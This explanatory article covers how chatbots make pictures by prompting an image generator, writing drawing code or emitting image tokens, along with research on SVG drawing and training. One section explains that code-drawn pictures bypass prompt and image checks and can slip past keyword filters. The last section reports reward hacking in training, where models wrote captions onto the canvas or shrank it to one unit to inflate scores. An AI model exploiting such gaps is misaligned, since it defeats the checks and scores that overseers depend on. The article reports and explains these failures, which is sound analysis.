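# Using large language models to generate images, and what this means for image safeguards

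## Three ways a chatbot can return a picture

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue a sequence. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people now routinely ask them for pictures. Users create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's interface for developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

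A chatbot can return a picture by three routes. On the prompt route, the language model writes a description and passes it to a separate image generator. On the code route, it writes drawing instructions that another program turns into a picture. On the image-token route, it produces the picture itself, piece by piece, as a list of numbered symbols. The user often cannot tell which route was used, but the route determines what a safeguard against harmful pictures can inspect.

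### Tokens, pixels and drawing code

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed list of numbered symbols. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each item on the list comes next. The software picks an item, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive generation. The probability of a three-token sequence is therefore p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), where the bar means "given". Tokens don't have to stand for pieces of text, which makes the image-token route possible.

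Most pictures on a screen are raster images, which are grids of coloured pixels with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A square image 1,024 pixels on a side has just over a million pixels, so it takes more than three million numbers to describe. A vector image is a set of drawing instructions, which can be very short. The usual format on the web is SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), which describes an image in plain text as shapes, coordinates and colours. The line `<rect x="0" y="300" width="400" height="100" fill="tan"/>` describes a tan strip, 400 units wide and 100 high, that could represent a floor. The strip becomes visible only when a browser or another program turns the code into pixels, a step called rendering.

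For years, chatbots relied on separate image generators, which were mostly diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real, captioned images and having the network estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise with no image underneath and repeatedly estimates and removes noise, guided by the prompt. Each step changes the whole image slightly, whereas an autoregressive model generates an image one piece at a time and doesn't revise earlier pieces.

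### A room with no elephants

*No elephants*, a One Useful Thing newsletter article about the image tools of early 2025, includes a useful request for telling the three routes apart. The user asks for a room with no elephants in it, annotated to show why there can't be any. The request is harmless but awkward, because the system has to pass along the word "elephants" together with the instruction to leave them out.

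In the first route, the prompt route, the language model reads the text of the request and writes a prompt for the image generator. The surrounding software delivers this prompt through a tool call, a message in a set format that the software recognises and acts on. The language model then has no further part in making the picture. The image generator converts the prompt into numbers that steer the removal of noise, and the pixels first exist inside the generator before they are returned to the chat. One Useful Thing describes a case in which the generator received the word "elephant" several times and put elephants in the room.

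A likely reason is that such generators train on captions, which usually describe what a picture shows and seldom what is missing, so the word "no" has little effect on the output. The chatbot's language model may have handled the negation correctly, but it could pass only a prompt to the generator. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the unwanted elephants to this gap between prompt rewriting and the image model. It adds that the gap also made content violations harder to pin down. That is plausible, because the fault could lie in the user's words, the rewritten prompt or what the generator made of it.

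The code route needs no second model. The language model might write one large rectangle for the back wall, another for the floor, a narrow one for the door, and beside the door a line of lettering that reads "too small for an elephant". The renderer draws the word "elephant" only as lettering, and no elephant appears in the picture unless the model also writes shapes that form one. The language model handles only text throughout. The browser produces the pixels, and the model has no access to them unless someone sends a picture back.

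That last condition caused trouble for the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who describes in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* how he got Google's Gemini 4 Neon to make a poster about the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot. The Google website he used does not render SVG, so the model had no way to spot visual mistakes, and Willison had to send images back to show where the lettering did not fit. He called the finished poster "pretty solid", and every element of it remained editable. A model that can run code can also draw in other formats, including web pages, PDF files and scripts for the 3D program Blender.

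On the image-token route, the model's list of tokens includes some that stand for pieces of a picture. The model reads the request and emits image tokens one after another, and a separately trained decoder turns the finished list into pixels. The language model holds the user's words and the growing picture in a single sequence, so the word "no" can directly influence each new piece. The software picks each token according to probabilities, so good training can make an elephant very unlikely but can't rule it out. One Useful Thing therefore overstates the case when it concludes that "you are guaranteed no elephants". In an example from the same article, OpenAI's GPT-4o mistakenly changed the word "Define" to "Definc" while restyling an infographic.

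A model that reads and produces both text and images in this way is called a unified model. Companies tend to advertise this ability as "native" image generation.

### The change of early 2025

Until March 2025, the large chatbots mostly used the prompt route. That month, Google and then OpenAI released native image generation within about two weeks of each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* gives the same order and notes that Google, like OpenAI, had emphasized accurate text in images and editing through conversation.

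OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, while image generation in GPT-4o was "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The company also listed new risks. For instance, the model could alter photographs of real people, and because it could follow detailed instructions and render text, it could in principle draw usable diagrams for making weapons.

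Despite the word "native", GPT-4o did not break completely with the prompt route. In the same document, OpenAI describes a chat model that can refuse to trigger image generation, and a further check that runs after a call to the "image generation tool". The product therefore still had a hand-off, whatever went on inside the network. Image tokens also may not have produced the whole image. According to Interconnects, the best outside guess was that GPT-4o made a rough first pass autoregressively, tile by tile, and that a diffusion model then finished the picture, starting from the rough version instead of random noise. If so, GPT-4o combined the image-token route with a diffusion model.

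### What the makers disclose in late 2026

OpenAI has since disclosed less about how its image models work. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it called the system a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI charges for image output by the token, but that is weak evidence of how the system works. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, also omits the architecture, but treats the image generator as a distinct component that receives text and sometimes images from the rest of the product. Developers can likewise send a prompt straight to the image model or let a chat model use it as a tool during a conversation, according to OpenAI's programming guide *Image generation*.

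The language side of the system, meanwhile, now does more of the work before any drawing starts. The "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 can search the web and reason about a request before producing a picture, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). In Images 2.6, released in November, developers can set how much the model plans a scene, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). This kind of planning is compatible with any of the three routes, so it doesn't show which one a system uses either.

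Google discloses a little more. It builds its image models, nicknamed Nano Banana, on its general language models. The Pro version is built on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), and Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Both documents count image output in tokens, with a limit of about 4,000 for Nano Banana 2, which suggests the image-token route. But *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture as a transformer (the standard design for language models) plus an "undisclosed rendering model". The largest images are 4,096 pixels on a side, or nearly 17 million pixels. If the language model contributes only those 4,000 tokens, each one has to account for a patch about 65 pixels square, and the rendering model must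 be supplying a great deal of the detail. Gemini users have since moved to a newer version, Nano Banana 2.1, according to TechRadar's *Puse a prueba el nuevo generador de imágenes Nano Banana 2.1*.

Anthropic's Claude draws pictures by writing code. Willison had expected the lack of an image generator to hurt Anthropic with business customers, but reconsidered after seeing Claude produce attractive presentations and website designs entirely in code. This is one experienced user's judgement, not a measurement, and Willison still favours dedicated image models for photorealistic pictures. The models that OpenAI and Google released in the second half of 2026 also draw well in code.

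The route therefore depends on the request as well as the company. Google's models can return the elephant-free room as either an SVG file or a Nano Banana raster. The file format doesn't reveal the route, because Images 2.6 can export finished images as SVG, as Mediasat notes.

### Text-only and text-output models

A chatbot's ability to draw a recognisable parrot in code doesn't show that a program can learn what parrots look like purely by reading, because nearly all current frontier models have also been exposed to images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as the model's inputs, and only text as its output. It is therefore a text-output model, which can make a picture only by writing code or a prompt. But it has been exposed to plenty of images, and what it learned from them may guide the coordinates it writes. The same is true of Gemini 4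 Neon, which could correct its poster from the images that Willison sent.

A text-only model has trained on text and code but never on images. If it draws a parrot, the shape must come from written descriptions, from drawing code that other people wrote, or from both. Only drawings from such a model can show what a model can learn from text alone. Text-only models are easy to confuse with text-output models because both can return the same kind of file.

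For safety, how a chatbot returns a picture matters more than whether its model was trained on photographs. A harmful drawing is just as harmful when it comes from a model that wasn't trained on photographs.

### Where a check can look

Each safeguard inspects one kind of object at one point in the chain. A prompt filter checks the request before the image is generated, and an output classifier checks the finished image. Each catches some violations that the other misses, as figures published by OpenAI show. OpenAI ran Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden images, and in the standard mode an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The image check flagged 598 of them and the prompt check flagged 529. Sixty were caught only by the prompt check and, by subtraction, 129 only by the image check. Both checks missed the remaining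 27.

Those figures come from a system in which every picture passes through an image generator, with checks before and after it. A picture written as code doesn't pass through the generator, so by default it skips both checks. In the arrangement OpenAI described for GPT-4o, prompt blocking begins once the chat model calls the image tool, and a model that answers in SVG never calls it. The model's training to refuse bad requests still applies, as does any filter on the chat text, but an output classifier has no pixels to examine unless the company renders the file first.

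A filter that searches the text for forbidden words would do badly here. If "elephant" were forbidden, the filter would flag the SVG file for the room with no elephants, because the label by the door contains that word. It could also miss a file that draws an elephant with only a few grey ellipses and a curved line for the trunk.

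## How a language model draws by writing code

To draw an elephant from grey ellipses, a language model has to choose each ellipse's size, position and colour, and which other shapes it overlaps. It writes all of these choices as text, which a renderer with no information about elephants then turns into pixels.

### A house in three shapes

Suppose a user asks for a small house on a canvas 100 units wide and 100 high. The model has to break the house into parts that simple shapes can stand for, such as a square wall, a door and a triangular roof. Then it needs numbers. SVG counts x from the left edge and y from the top edge, so a larger y means lower down in the picture. Pasted into a web page, these lines draw the house:

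```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect x="30" y="50" width="40" height="40" fill="tan"/>
  <rect x="45" y="70" width="10" height="20" fill="brown"/>
  <polygon points="25,50 75,50 50,25" fill="red"/>
</svg>
```

The wall starts 30 units from the left and 50 from the top. It measures 40 by 40, so its bottom edge is at y = 90. The door starts at y = 70 and is 20 high, so it reaches the same edge. Two corners of the roof lie at y = 50, level with the top of the wall, and extend 5 units past it on either side as eaves. The third corner, at (50, 25), is the peak, halfway between the other two and 25 units higher.

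A renderer works through the file from top to bottom. For each shape, it calculates which pixels fall inside the outline and gives them the fill colour, painting over whatever was there. If the model had written the door before the wall, the wall would have covered the door. The same file can produce an image of 10,000 pixels or a million.

Changing one number, so that the roof's third corner is at (50, 75), makes the triangle hang down over the wall. Its tip covers the top of the door, and the house looks more like an envelope. The code is still valid and the renderer reports no error, because SVG's rules only cover how to write a polygon, not which way a roof should point.

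The model writes these numbers as it writes words, one token at a time. When it reaches the roof, the wall's y = 50 is already in the sequence, which makes a matching 50 more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Ordinary training also does little to distinguish errors that ruin a picture from minor ones. SVG models typically learn from individual tokens without seeing the rendered picture, according to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual material. In such training, a 75 in place of a 25 counts as one wrong token, whether it moves a cloud or turns a roof upside down. Some newer training methods do score the rendered picture.

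Larger drawings follow the same procedure. In October 2025, for example, a model drew a pelican on a bicycle, in a file from Simon Willison's GitHub account (simonw, 2025). The model began with a sky-blue rectangle over the whole canvas, added a green strip for the ground, and then started on the bicycle, labelling each part with a comment in the code. The order and the labels make sense, but the line labelled "Main frame" forms the outline of a low table, running up from (200, 350) to (300, 300), straight across to (400, 300) and down to (450, 350).

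### The vision check-up of 2024

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT had language models draw by writing code, to try to measure how much a model can learn about the visible world from text. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They also tried Llama 2, GPT-J and GPT-2, but those models could not reliably write drawing code that ran.

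Each model drew in four languages. Matplotlib is a charting library for Python, turtle moves a pen around the screen, Processing is a language for visual art, and TikZ makes figures for scientific papers. The group reasoned that a model able to draw the same thing in several languages might have some knowledge of it that didn't depend on the language.

The requests had three levels of difficulty. The easiest were 1,500 arrangements of points, lines and simple 2D and 3D shapes, with specified colours, textures and positions. The middle level used the 1,000 most frequent objects in a collection of labelled photographs. The hardest used 1,000 captions of whole scenes, such as a chef standing next to a counter with jars.

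Sharma and colleagues scored the drawings with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP compared each drawing with every caption at the same level, and the score was the rank of the correct caption, as a percentage. A random drawing would score 50% on average. When a model drew a cabin, for example, "a cabin" ranked fourth out of 1,000, behind "an embrasure", "an open plan" and "buildings". CLIP learned mostly from natural images, so its scores for crude clip art might have been unreliable. To check this, the researchers had people choose between pairs of drawings for 300 of the concepts, and their preferences correlated with CLIP's at about 0.82.

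The models could draw a surprising amount, including a row of bicycles and a birthday cake in the shape of a car. They scored highest on shapes, lower on objects and lowest on scenes. GPT-4 did best and text-davinci-003 worst, and all the models did best when they wrote code in the programming language Processing. Some drawings were sparse, and others showed only part of what the caption described. Every model struggled to draw digits, in every programming language. None of the drawings looked close to photorealistic, which the researchers attributed partly to missing texture and imprecise shapes.

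The models were worse at reading code than writing it, so a model could produce a decent drawing of something and then fail to recognise a person's drawing of it from the code. The group asked people to draw objects and scenes with a simple tool that recorded each step as Processing code, then gave the models the code and five possible captions. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-3.5 scored 38% on scenes, but GPT-4 scored only 21% on scenes and 23% on objects.

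Even so, the models could improve their drawings without seeing them. The group gave a model its code back, told it that the code did not accurately represent the concept, and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's average score approached GPT-4's. The corrected drawings also beat the best of 20 independent tries, so more attempts alone can't explain the gain. But the process was uneven. GPT-3.5 kept restarting a drawing of a bat, made a reasonable drawing of a bucket worse, and never managed to draw a clothespin.

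### Learning to recognise photographs from drawings

In the last experiment, the group tested whether training on the drawings could help a network recognise real photographs. They collected 80,000 drawings and blended random sets of six to make 1.3 million training images. They then trained an image-recognition network on these without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images.

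The group then froze the network and trained one final layer on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The results therefore depend on visual features learned from drawings and on a final layer that learned from photographs to match those features to category names. The group repeated the procedure with other sets of training images for comparison.

| Images used to train the network | Photographs classified correctly |
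|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language-model drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| Language-model drawings, all | 36.2% |
| Images from StyleGAN, a program that generates varied patterns | 38.1% |
| Shaders-21k, pictures from thousands of human-written programs | 44.8% |
| Shaders-21k and all language-model drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

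The drawings were clearly useful, since they raised the network's score from 4.4% to 36.2%. MIT CSAIL's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, a news article from the group's own laboratory, overstates the result by saying that the system beat other computer-generated image sets. The drawings alone did worse than StyleGAN and Shaders-21k, and came out ahead only when combined with Shaders-21k, by 1.2 percentage points. On a second test, which looked for similar photographs without training a final layer, the combination led by only about a tenth of a point.

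### Which of the models were text-only

Sharma and colleagues call their models text-only, and the models did read and write only text during the experiment. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), GPT-4 had the same training process as GPT-4 with vision, the version that accepts pictures, and that process began with predicting the next word on a large dataset of text and images. The group was careful to use GPT-4 without vision, but this only prevented the model from taking images as input. GPT-4's drawings therefore can't show what a model learns from text alone.

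The two GPT-3.5 models are better evidence. OpenAI released them as text models, and there is no public sign that it trained them on images. MIT CSAIL acknowledges that the group had no access to the training data, so some doubt remains.

The main results don't depend on GPT-4. Without its drawings, the recognition network still reached 33.6%, well above the result for fractals, and the combination with Shaders-21k lost only a quarter of a point. The self-correction result came from GPT-3.5. It is reasonable to conclude that a model can learn a fair amount about shapes, colours and layout without training on any pictures.

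The model may have learned this from code rather than prose. The group counts all strings on the internet as text, and these include a great deal of drawing code, some of it with comments that name each part. A model could in principle have memorised a program for a bicycle and reproduced it. But memorisation makes it hard to explain the car-shaped cake, the gradual improvement over rounds of correction, or why GPT-3.5 drew the same object quite differently from one attempt to the next. Still, these results don't show how much the models learned from descriptions of bicycles and how much from code that draws them.

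Newer models provide more evidence against simple copying, although they have been exposed to images and so offer little evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra draw the same requests with different tools, in separate sessions. They shrank each picture to 16 by 16 grey squares and compared the patterns of light and dark. For drawings of the same request, the correlation was 0.66 between two SVG drawings, 0.60 across different 2D drawing languages, and 0.56 when the model used a mouse in a paint program. Drawings of different requests had a correlation of 0.01.

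If the model were reproducing stored SVG files, its mouse drawings would probably not match. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model produces all the versions from a single internal representation of the scene, though they call their investigation exploratory. Convention might also explain much of the agreement. Most people who draw a sunset over the sea put the sun in roughly the same place, and a model could learn that habit without forming anything like a mental picture.

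Research on a model's internal activity suggests something similar. Anthropic researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. According to the summary that Willison (2025) quotes in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, they found one that responds to eyes in SVG code, in prose and in faces made of typed characters. In the full post, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

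### Pelicans and posters

The best-known test of drawing by code began partly as a joke. Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, asked 16 models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that the training data contained no such files. One Claude model drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle.

As the test became famous, people began to ask whether AI companies were training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that they would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and see whether the results were worse. That check would expose a company that had trained on pelicans, but not one that had trained on SVG drawing in general, which has happened. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, the running log of his results, Willison (2026) writes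 that Google is the only company where he knows staff have invested in SVG specifically. The drawings are still real after such training, but the pelican is a weaker sign of general ability.

By October 2026, the leading models no longer drew crude bicycles. GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, drew a correct frame and put the pelican's feet on pedals on either side of it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon added a scarf, a hat and fish in the basket. The remaining errors were small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, put both legs on the same side of the frame, and Meta's Muse Wonder left out one bar of the bicycle. The pelican test is still informal, with one person looking at a handful of drawings per model, but the change since 2024 is too large to be explained by that person's taste.

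Willison now uses drawing code for practical work too. For the kākāpō poster of November 2026, he asked Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s look and told it to do its research first. The Google website searched for the bird's population figures, and Willison checked them all and found them correct. He then asked for a more realistic face. He reports that recent language models can also make 3D models, textures and small moving figures for video games entirely in code.

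Willison prefers code to image generators for diagrams, posters and interface designs because of how each works. Lettering in an SVG file comes from a font, so every "e" has the same shape, but an image generator draws each letter afresh and sometimes gets one wrong. The user can also move or recolour one part of an SVG file without changing the rest, whereas a raster image has no separate parts to edit.

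In a broader test, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 200 requests, ranging from photographic scenes to diagrams, and let it draw with canvas, a browser feature for drawing images with JavaScript. The model could look at its work between steps. An automated judge checked each picture against a list of requirements, such as the right objects, counts, positions and words. Each picture was also compared with one by gpt-image-1, an OpenAI image generator from 2025, to decide which was better overall. Ties counted as half a win.

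| Subject | Requirements met: Astra, by code | Requirements met: gpt-image-1 | Requirements met: gpt-image-2 | Astra's win rate against gpt-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 13.0% |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 6.0% |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% | 24.4% |
| Stylized illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 92.4% | 35.2% |
| Design and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
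| All requests | 85.8% | 68.8% | 90.7% | 47.7% |

Astra's drawings of people met slightly more of the requirements than the generator's pictures but won only 6% of the comparisons. They had the right things in the right places, but they didn't look right. The code won easily on diagrams and designs, where content and placement matter most. The win rates would probably be lower against the newer gpt-image-2, which met more requirements than Astra overall. The results also rely largely on automated judges, with limited checking by people.

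### Other drawing languages

SVG is convenient because a complete picture fits in one text file, but other formats suit some pictures better. A plain SVG file usually lists each shape separately, whereas a canvas program can use a loop to scatter 500 leaves over a tree in a few lines of code, varying the size and colour of each. HTML handles text and layout well. A Blender script describes objects, materials, lamps and a camera, and Blender calculates what the camera would record. A shader is a small program that computes the colour of every pixel from a formula, which suits clouds, water and other patterns with no fixed outline.

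In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the choice of language made a modest difference. Astra met 85.8% of the requirements with canvas, 83.2% with SVG and 76.8% with Blender. It met the fewest, 71.5%, when it could place only basic shapes such as rectangles, ellipses, polygons and lines.

### Drawing without a view of the picture

Astra did only slightly worse when it couldn't see what it had drawn. When Zhou and colleagues let it run its canvas programs but withheld the rendered images, it met 83.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% when it could see them.

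One reason is that the model can check a lot by reading the numbers in its code. In the house example, it can check that the roof meets the wall by comparing two values of y. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation on LLMs' Visual Understanding Ability Using SVG for Image-Text Bridging*, gave GPT-4 the SVG code for pictures of six coloured shapes and asked questions such as which shape was closest to the grey one. GPT-4 answered 50% of the questions correctly when told to be brief and 89% when told to reason step by step.

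Code can even be easier for a model to interpret than a picture. Zhou and colleagues had Astra redraw 200 images as SVG and then answer a question about each. It got 74% right from the original images, 69% from its own code and 65% from the drawings rendered from that code. In one case it miscounted the buttons on a garment in the photograph but got the number right from the code, where each button was a separate item.

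This kind of checking fails when a picture depends on the overall impression of many small marks. Cai and colleagues also traced handwritten digits into SVG outlines, and GPT-4 named only 20% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Most models still do poorly at this. *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models small pictures as grids of numbers, each number standing for a colour, and asked them to pick the subject from ten options. GPT-6 Astra was right 67.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2%. The other five models scored between 12.5% and 35.3%.

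Lettering also causes trouble, because the SVG file contains the words and the type size but the renderer supplies the font, and fonts differ in width. If a model allows 6 units for each letter of a 10-letter label and draws a background 60 units wide, a font that averages 7 units per letter will make the label 70 units wide, and it will stick out at the ends. Nothing in the file shows this problem, which is probably why the lettering on Willison's poster went wrong. A model that can run code can avoid it by measuring the text first. In one session that Zhou and colleagues describe, Astra had the software measure a headline in two sets of fonts, which gave widths of 583.8 and 581.2 pixels, before placing the text.

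### Texture, faces and long files

Photographs are hard to draw in code because much of what they contain has no outline. A raster image may need three million numbers, while an SVG file with 1,000 shapes and ten numbers per shape contains 10,000. That is plenty for a poster, where large areas have a single colour. On a face, the tone changes slightly from one pixel to the next, and people notice small mistakes. The model can suggest texture with gradients, blurs and artificial noise, but it must still choose where each one goes.

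In detailed comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, Astra's canvas drawings beat gpt-image-1's images 78% of the time on lettering, but only 18% on light, 15% on anatomy and 13% on materials. Using Blender, which simulates how light travels through a scene, raised the figure for light only to 24%, and the figure for anatomy slipped to 14%. Blender can light a face correctly, but the model still has to get the shape of the face right.

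Extra effort didn't close the gap either. When the group gave Astra four times its usual budget to refine its drawings, the share of requirements met rose from 85.6% to 86.8%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the longer efforts 50.5% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Effort also takes time and money, even for simple subjects. GPT-6.1 Terra's pelican took 4 minutes and 11 seconds and cost 11 cents, the price of about 22,600 of the model's tokens.

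A model could also draw without shapes, by writing out the colour of every pixel. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a grid of numbers and a palette of up to eight colours. Larger grids allow more detail, but they give the model more numbers to keep consistent. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 numbers, a 128 by 128 grid has 16,384, and a 1,024 by 1,024 grid would have over a million. Most models got worse as the grids grew. In a test where software matched each picture to one of 500 labels, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 87% at 16 by 16 to 72% at 64 by 64. GPT-6 Astra rose from 87% to 94% over the same range, and its quality declined only a little on the largest grids, which were still no bigger than an icon on a computer screen.

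In a stranger version of the same idea, Zhou and colleagues asked Astra for the colour of one pixel of the Mona Lisa at a time, using a new session for each of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 picture. No session had access to another session's answers. The assembled picture shows a pale oval face, dark hair, a dark body and a lighter patch where the hands belong, but no clear facial features.

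## Training language models to write better drawings

Developers can train a language model to draw better in two ways. With fine-tuning, they take a model that already handles text and code and train it on a large collection of SVG files to reproduce each file from its description. With reinforcement learning, the model makes its own drawings, software renders and scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Several groups fine-tune a model first and then use reinforcement learning.

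### Learning from existing files

Fine-tuning has the same goal as ordinary language-model training, which is to give each correct next token a high probability. For a description c and an SVG file with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training reduces a quantity known as the loss:

loss = −log p(x₁ | c) − log p(x₂ | c, x₁) − log p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) − …

In the house drawing, the correct roof coordinate is 25. If the model gives 25 a probability of 0.1, this adds 2.3 to the loss, whether it puts the remaining 0.9 on the nearly identical 26 or on the 75 that ruined the roof.

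The method needs many files. For *StarVector*, Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues (2023) collected 2.1 million SVG training files from public code on GitHub. They rendered each file and had two image-captioning models describe the result, which produced about 4 million caption-file pairs. Their model, StarVector, can start from a caption or a picture. It writes ordinary SVG, including circles and editable text, whereas earlier neural systems mostly built everything from curves.

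A year later, Xing, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering LLMs to Understand and Generate Complex Vector Graphics*, collected a smaller set of about 250,000 colourful SVG files and turned them into 580,000 training examples, some for drawing and some for describing a drawing. They also gave the model 55 new tokens that stand only for parts of SVG: 15 for tags such as `<path>`, 30 for attributes such as the fill colour, and 10 for path commands such as "move the pen" or "draw a line". Without these, the model would use the same token for "path" in an SVG file and "path" in a story about a garden. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers. Each new token started with the average of the lists for the words in its description, so the model didn't have to learn its meaning from scratch.

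Cleaning the files can matter even more. In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same small model once on raw files and once on standardised ones. To standardise the files, they converted every shape to a path, kept only five path commands and rounded all coordinates to whole numbers. This raised the share of drawings that rendered from 68% to 99%. It also improved FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of reference pictures, from 121.5 to 32.2 (lower is better). Converting shapes to paths is the opposite of StarVector's approach, and it makes a circle harder for a person to edit.

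Besides treating large and small mistakes alike, fine-tuning only trains the model to continue from correct earlier tokens. When the model draws for a user, it continues from its own tokens, so one early error can leave it with a sequence that appeared in no training file. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a picture needs a long file, StarVector often starts repeating itself or adding things that aren't there.

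### Scoring the rendered picture

The model writes a drawing by picking whole tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually, so training can't use the ideal method of working backwards from the picture to calculate how to change each number in the file. Reinforcement learning can be used instead because it needs only a score for the finished picture.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained a model this way. For each caption, the model writes a group of SVG files. A renderer tries to turn each file into a picture, and any file that fails gets a reward of 0. For the others, a model similar to CLIP, called SigLIP, converts the caption into one list of numbers and the picture into another. The cosine of the angle between the lists measures how well they match, from −1 to 1, and a simple formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

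reward = (cosine + 1) / 2

The training then compares each drawing with the others for the same caption, which is why the method has the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each drawing gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four drawings have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25. The average squared difference from the mean is 0.0325, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.18.

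| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the last two drawings and lowers the probability of those in the first two. The drawing that scored 0.2 may have rendered correctly, but it still counts as a bad example because its score is below the group's average. Every token in a drawing gets the same advantage, so the tokens for a good sun become less likely if a bad house pulls the drawing's score below average. Over many drawings, the kinds of sun that tend to raise the score should become more likely. If all four rewards were equal, the model would learn nothing from the group.

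The method also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When Chen and colleagues set the same limit of 20% for increases and decreases, the model's drawings became repetitive, so they raised the limit for increases to 28%.

They applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using about 95,000 captions, half describing photographs and half describing illustrations. The model never received a correct SVG file to copy. To test the model, they wrote 3,200 requests for particular colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects, and had one of Google's Gemini models score the pictures out of 100.

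| Requirement | Qwen before | Qwen after | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 7.1 | 84.3 | 62.2 | 90.5 |
| Shape | 10.0 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 85.6 |
| Texture | 1.7 | 46.0 | 34.3 | 82.4 |
| Position in 2D | 5.2 | 55.7 | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| Position in 3D | 5.8 | 53.9 | 37.3 | 74.4 |
| Counting | 16.1 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 89.4 |
| Overall | 8.8 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 84.8 |

Colour improved most, probably because it takes a single attribute in the code, while making an apple look metallic takes extra shapes for highlights and reflections. But the scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues give texture scores of both 46.0 and 54.9 for the model after 750 training steps, and 35.7 for the model 30 steps later. The overall gain of 52 points is far too large for noise to explain, but noise could explain the trained model's 3.4-point lead over DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model.

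Training also changed how the model composed its drawings. Early on, it built a motorcycle from four labelled parts. Later it used eight and positioned them better. It started adding unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake. It drew one elephant too large for the canvas and let the edge crop it, which is easier than fitting every coordinate inside the frame.

Making many drawings with the untrained model and keeping the best would not be a practical substitute for training. Chen and colleagues estimate that an early version of the model would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per caption to match later versions. This estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from a fitted line, but even a far smaller number would be too many.

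### High scores for bad drawings

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the picture. CLIP responds to written words, so a model can easily earn a high reward by writing the caption across the canvas. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any file that contained SVG text, while Rodriguez and colleagues removed the text before scoring. Both fixes work, but they give the model no useful practice with lettering, which is one of the main advantages of drawing in code.

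Rodriguez and colleagues found a stranger case when they trained models to copy a picture as SVG. The software rendered each drawing at the size set in the drawing's code and shrank the original to match. The model began to set the canvas to one unit by one unit, which removed almost all the detail from both pictures and made them match nearly perfectly. The group fixed this by always rendering at the original's size.

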